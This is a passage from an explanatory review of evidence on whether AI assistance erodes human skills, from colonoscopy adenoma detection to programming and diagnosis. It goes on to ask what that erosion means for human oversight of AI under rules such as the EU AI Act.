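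For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps with the Polish interval. A rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the two estimates do not clearly conflict. The studies also measured different things. A doctor who began to miss only tiny adenomas would have a lower ADR but might still detect polyps of 5 millimetres or more just as well. Pedersen also measured performance after CADe use had ended, when any effect on attention could have worn off.

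The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on CADe too little for it to affect them, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise*. They found that most late-career doctors chose to stop using CADe because its false alarms distracted them, while early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert. Thirteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that installing a system may not expose every doctor to it equally.

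The studies give little support for a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists. A temporary fall in unaided detection while they still use AI on other days is more plausible, but the evidence comes from one study, whose findings have a serious alternative explanation.

### How often must AI be available to make up for a fall?

If AI does weaken unaided detection, a hospital can still come out ahead, provided that AI is available often enough. Let *b* be the detection rate before AI, *u* the unaided rate afterwards and *a* the rate with AI. If AI is available in a share *p* of procedures, the overall rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*u*. Setting this equal to *b* gives the break-even share:

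*p* = (*b* − *u*) / (*a* − *u*)

The Polish study supplies *b* = 28.4 and *u* = 22.4. The answer then depends heavily on how much AI helps:

| Assumed benefit of AI | Rate with AI (*a*) | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.1 points above *b*, from the pooled trials | 36.5% | 43% |
| 4.9 points above *b*, from the VA trial | 33.3% | 55% |
| 8.1 points above *u*, if AI use had weakened the trials' control groups | 30.5% | 74% |
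| No gain over *b* | 28.4% | 100% |
| The rate observed on Polish AI days | 25.3% | No share is enough |

AI may not improve detection at some hospitals. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people, found a significant increase in detection only in one exploratory subgroup, and small adenomas accounted for that increase. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports no benefit among highly experienced doctors.

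All of these figures assume that AI caused the entire Polish fall. If part of it came from the change in patients, the break-even share based on the trial gains is lower, and if all of it did, there is no loss to offset. The formula also assumes that *u* stays the same however often AI is available. If doctors who rarely work without AI get even worse, the break-even share rises. Adding the VA gain to the Polish rate is crude, because VA doctors started from a much higher rate. Using that trial's odds ratio of 1.22 instead gives a break-even share of 59 percent.

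The calculation also treats every colonoscopy that detects an adenoma as equally valuable. Many of the extra adenomas that doctors find with AI are tiny. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

The trial's 54.9 percent figure covers all colonoscopies at the equipped VA hospitals, whether or not the doctor had the device on. The average patient there therefore became more likely to have an adenoma found, regardless of any change in unaided detection. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the VA has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities. That should make unaided procedures rarer, but it also removes the control hospitals that a follow-up study of deskilling would need.

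### Practice and audits without AI

In their published reply to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the change is better understood as *skill reallocation* than as "deskilling". By this they mean that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden areas of the bowel or judging which growths matter. In their view, this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong.

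The conclusion that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening goes beyond the data. Reallocation implies that doctors got better at something else, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how thoroughly doctors exposed the bowel, and the number of advanced adenomas the doctors found did not rise.

The practical proposals do not depend on the term. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule AI-free periods in routine work or simulation, much as aviation regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees, along with teaching on sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that the Polish ADR did not include.

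Practising with the AI off is a sensible but unproven way to preserve skill. The Polish doctors already worked without AI in 47 percent of the procedures counted after it was installed. If the fall in detection was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they miss, or a reminder to search more actively when the AI is off.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This is the more important of their proposals, because a combined rate can rise while unaided detection falls. But by a standard formula, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures before AI and 820 afterwards to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Few individual doctors will reach that number quickly, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

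The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy adopted part of this approach in its 2026 curriculum. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out six statements, based on expert opinion because prospective studies were lacking. It recommends that doctors have basic competence in standard endoscopy before they use AI, learn about automation bias and not rely exclusively on AI for decisions. It also recommends that hospitals monitor indicators such as adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after introducing a system. Hospitals that see unwanted effects may consider removing the system, and might need a period without AI to judge the doctors' own ability.

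None of the curriculum's six statements requires regular practice without AI. The curriculum also makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence. The Norwegian trial does not provide that evidence, because all its doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

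## What skill loss means for human oversight of AI

*Human oversight* is an arrangement in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. If handing work to AI weakens the people who oversee it, this safeguard gets worse the more they use the system. The argument has four steps:

1. Overseeing an AI system requires a person to notice and correct its errors.
2. That ability depends on practice at the task.
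3. When AI does the task, people get less practice.
4. Oversight therefore weakens as people delegate more.

*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review of AI in the workplace, also describes unused skills leading to a weaker ability to detect system errors. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people need to be good at doing a task to check it.

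### Does checking need the same skill as doing?

In some fields, checking work mostly does not require the skill to produce it. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Nobody has to be able to find the proof, or even follow it, to know that it is valid. Formal software verification applies the same method to programs. An engineer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a machine-checked proof shows that the program meets it.

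A person still has to judge whether the specification is right. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof that a program never crashes does not show that its answers are correct, and a slip in a mathematical definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. Reading a specification usually takes far less work than following the proof, but spotting what the specification leaves out takes knowledge of the field, which people don't gain by running the checker.

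A valid proof can also have authors who do not understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Each paper now needs a video in which an author explains it. The *Author Video Instructions* set a length of 20 to 30 minutes and forbid AI-generated presentations. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching 20 minutes of video for each paper would take 555 hours in total, or less than six hours for each of the 99 committee members.

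The rule gives authors a reason to understand their proofs before submitting them. But explaining a result is a different ability from finding a mistake in it. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question, so a well-rehearsed author might pass without being able to spot a false step.

Most work can't be checked automatically. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that AI helps doctors most where its output is easy to check. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on a mammogram, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it fits the trials in the review, which found clear gains in detecting cancers and adenomas and none in open-ended diagnosis.

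When AI marks an image, readers can check the marks quickly, but to find what the AI missed they must search the whole image, just as they would without AI. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with AI. The drop is automation bias rather than a loss of skill, and the researchers deliberately used a test set with many AI errors, so the figures do not apply directly to ordinary screening.

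### What happens to people's own ability

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

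Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who didn't (p = 0.010), and were not significantly faster at the tasks. InfoQ (2026) gives the average scores as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill an overseer of AI-written code probably needs most. The group without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by resolving those errors.

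This is a failure to acquire a skill, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. It isn't only a problem for beginners, since more than half of them had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the group as "mostly junior".

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, while the four who had it write all the code averaged 39 percent. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin also paid a flat fee and told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which encourages delegation more than a job where people will need the library again.

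Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, and some had a GPT-5 assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then took the assistant away and gave everyone three more problems:

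| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect because it excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

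This is not skill fade, because adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Reduced effort fits better, since people could skip problems without penalty and those who had used AI tended to skip more. But reduced effort may not explain the whole gap. Skipping would account for only about half of it in each experiment, even if AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest could come from careless work, or from the other group's practice on the earlier problems. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so a professional with more at stake might try harder. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

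Neither paper shows that established experts lose skills by using AI. The evidence for that is still the weak diagnostic skills of airline pilots and the disputed fall in unaided adenoma detection in Poland. The case is stronger for people who learn a job with AI from the start and later have to oversee it. They may also learn distorted skills from wrong or biased AI output, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "mis-skilling". They are then unlikely to notice when the system makes the errors they learned from it.

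### Would people notice their own decline?

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people who work with AI might not notice their skills decaying. A surgeon who stops operating knows that their skills may be rusty, but one who operates with an AI assistant every day sees good results and so has little reason to suspect that they would do worse alone. Learners may likewise mistake performing well with AI for understanding.

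This is a hypothesis, and Macnamara and colleagues present no new data. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Many airline pilots knew their manual skills had declined but seemed to underestimate how much. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group reported learning less than the other group did, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they answered these questions after the quiz, which may have exposed the gaps. Without the quiz, they might have felt more confident. If so, an organisation cannot count on its overseers to ask for practice when they need it.

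### What the EU AI Act requires

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring and many medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

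Knowing that AI can be wrong may not be enough to guard against its errors. Sánchez describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

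None of these duties applies yet. Sánchez reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including most AI-enabled medical devices. In the press release *AI Act*, the European Parliament (2026) says the amendment keeps the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only gained time.

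Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure or maintain unaided performance. A regulator or court could decide that "necessary competence" includes being able to do the task without AI, at least where an overseer needs that ability to spot errors. But Article 26 sets no baseline, test or interval, and its monitoring duty covers the system, not the overseer. A hospital could appoint a highly skilled overseer in 2028 and never check whether they kept their skills. The rules for American nuclear operators are much more specific, requiring minimum shifts and annual tests.

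Sánchez makes a related criticism of oversight rules in general, that a person can satisfy them by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

### Maintain the skill, or rely on other safeguards?

Supporters of practice and testing want organisations to fill this gap themselves. Sánchez proposes that hospital units regularly audit how well doctors perform without AI, and that doctors list possible diagnoses themselves before consulting it. Neither proposal has been tested, nor have the AI-free sessions that endoscopists have proposed.

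There is some evidence that expertise helps when AI is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from AI. When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for inexperienced ones. When it was right, both groups were correct about 80 percent of the time. Experience therefore helped radiologists resist wrong advice, but not nearly enough for a hospital to rely on it alone.

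The case for putting the effort elsewhere starts with tasks that AI already does better than people. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors scored a median of 76 percent on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial had only 50 doctors and six cases, and the doctors used the model as a resource rather than checking its finished answers. But it shows that adding a person to a better system can make the result worse. Bainbridge had already doubted that people could usefully monitor decisions a computer makes better than they do.

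Some arithmetic shows when a human check helps. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct answers. If all errors do equal harm, the check improves results only when

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

If an AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, an overseer who corrects half of its errors reduces the total number of errors only if they change fewer than 5.6 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, that limit falls to 0.5 percent. Better AI therefore makes it harder for an overseer to improve the results, even if the overseer's skills are intact. Skill loss also makes it harder, because the overseer corrects fewer of the AI's errors and may spoil more of its correct answers.

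If each AI error does 100 times as much harm as a mistaken override, the limit in the second example rises from 0.5 percent to about 50 percent. So a check that would be wasteful for routine document sorting can be worthwhile for a system that could kill someone.

Case-by-case checks also miss some failures that other safeguards can catch. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis-prediction model made by Epic, a medical-records company, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers then compared its alerts with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Doctors, who saw one patient at a time, could not have measured that miss rate. Sánchez recommends testing systems locally before use and monitoring them for changes in performance.

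These safeguards still need human skill, because someone has to establish the right answer to judge the AI against. For sepsis, hospital records can later supply much of that answer. If nobody followed up a mammogram, an expert may have to read the image without AI. But an organisation needs far fewer people for this than for checking every case, so it can give them regular practice without AI and test them.

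Macnamara and colleagues accept that maintaining human skills may become unnecessary for tasks where AI is nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances. They doubt medicine will meet that standard, because new viruses and unusual injuries will keep producing cases unlike those in the AI's training data. An average accuracy score is weak evidence of how the AI will handle such cases. A hospital should therefore test the AI specifically on unfamiliar cases, and know who would take over if it failed, before letting its doctors' unaided skills fade.
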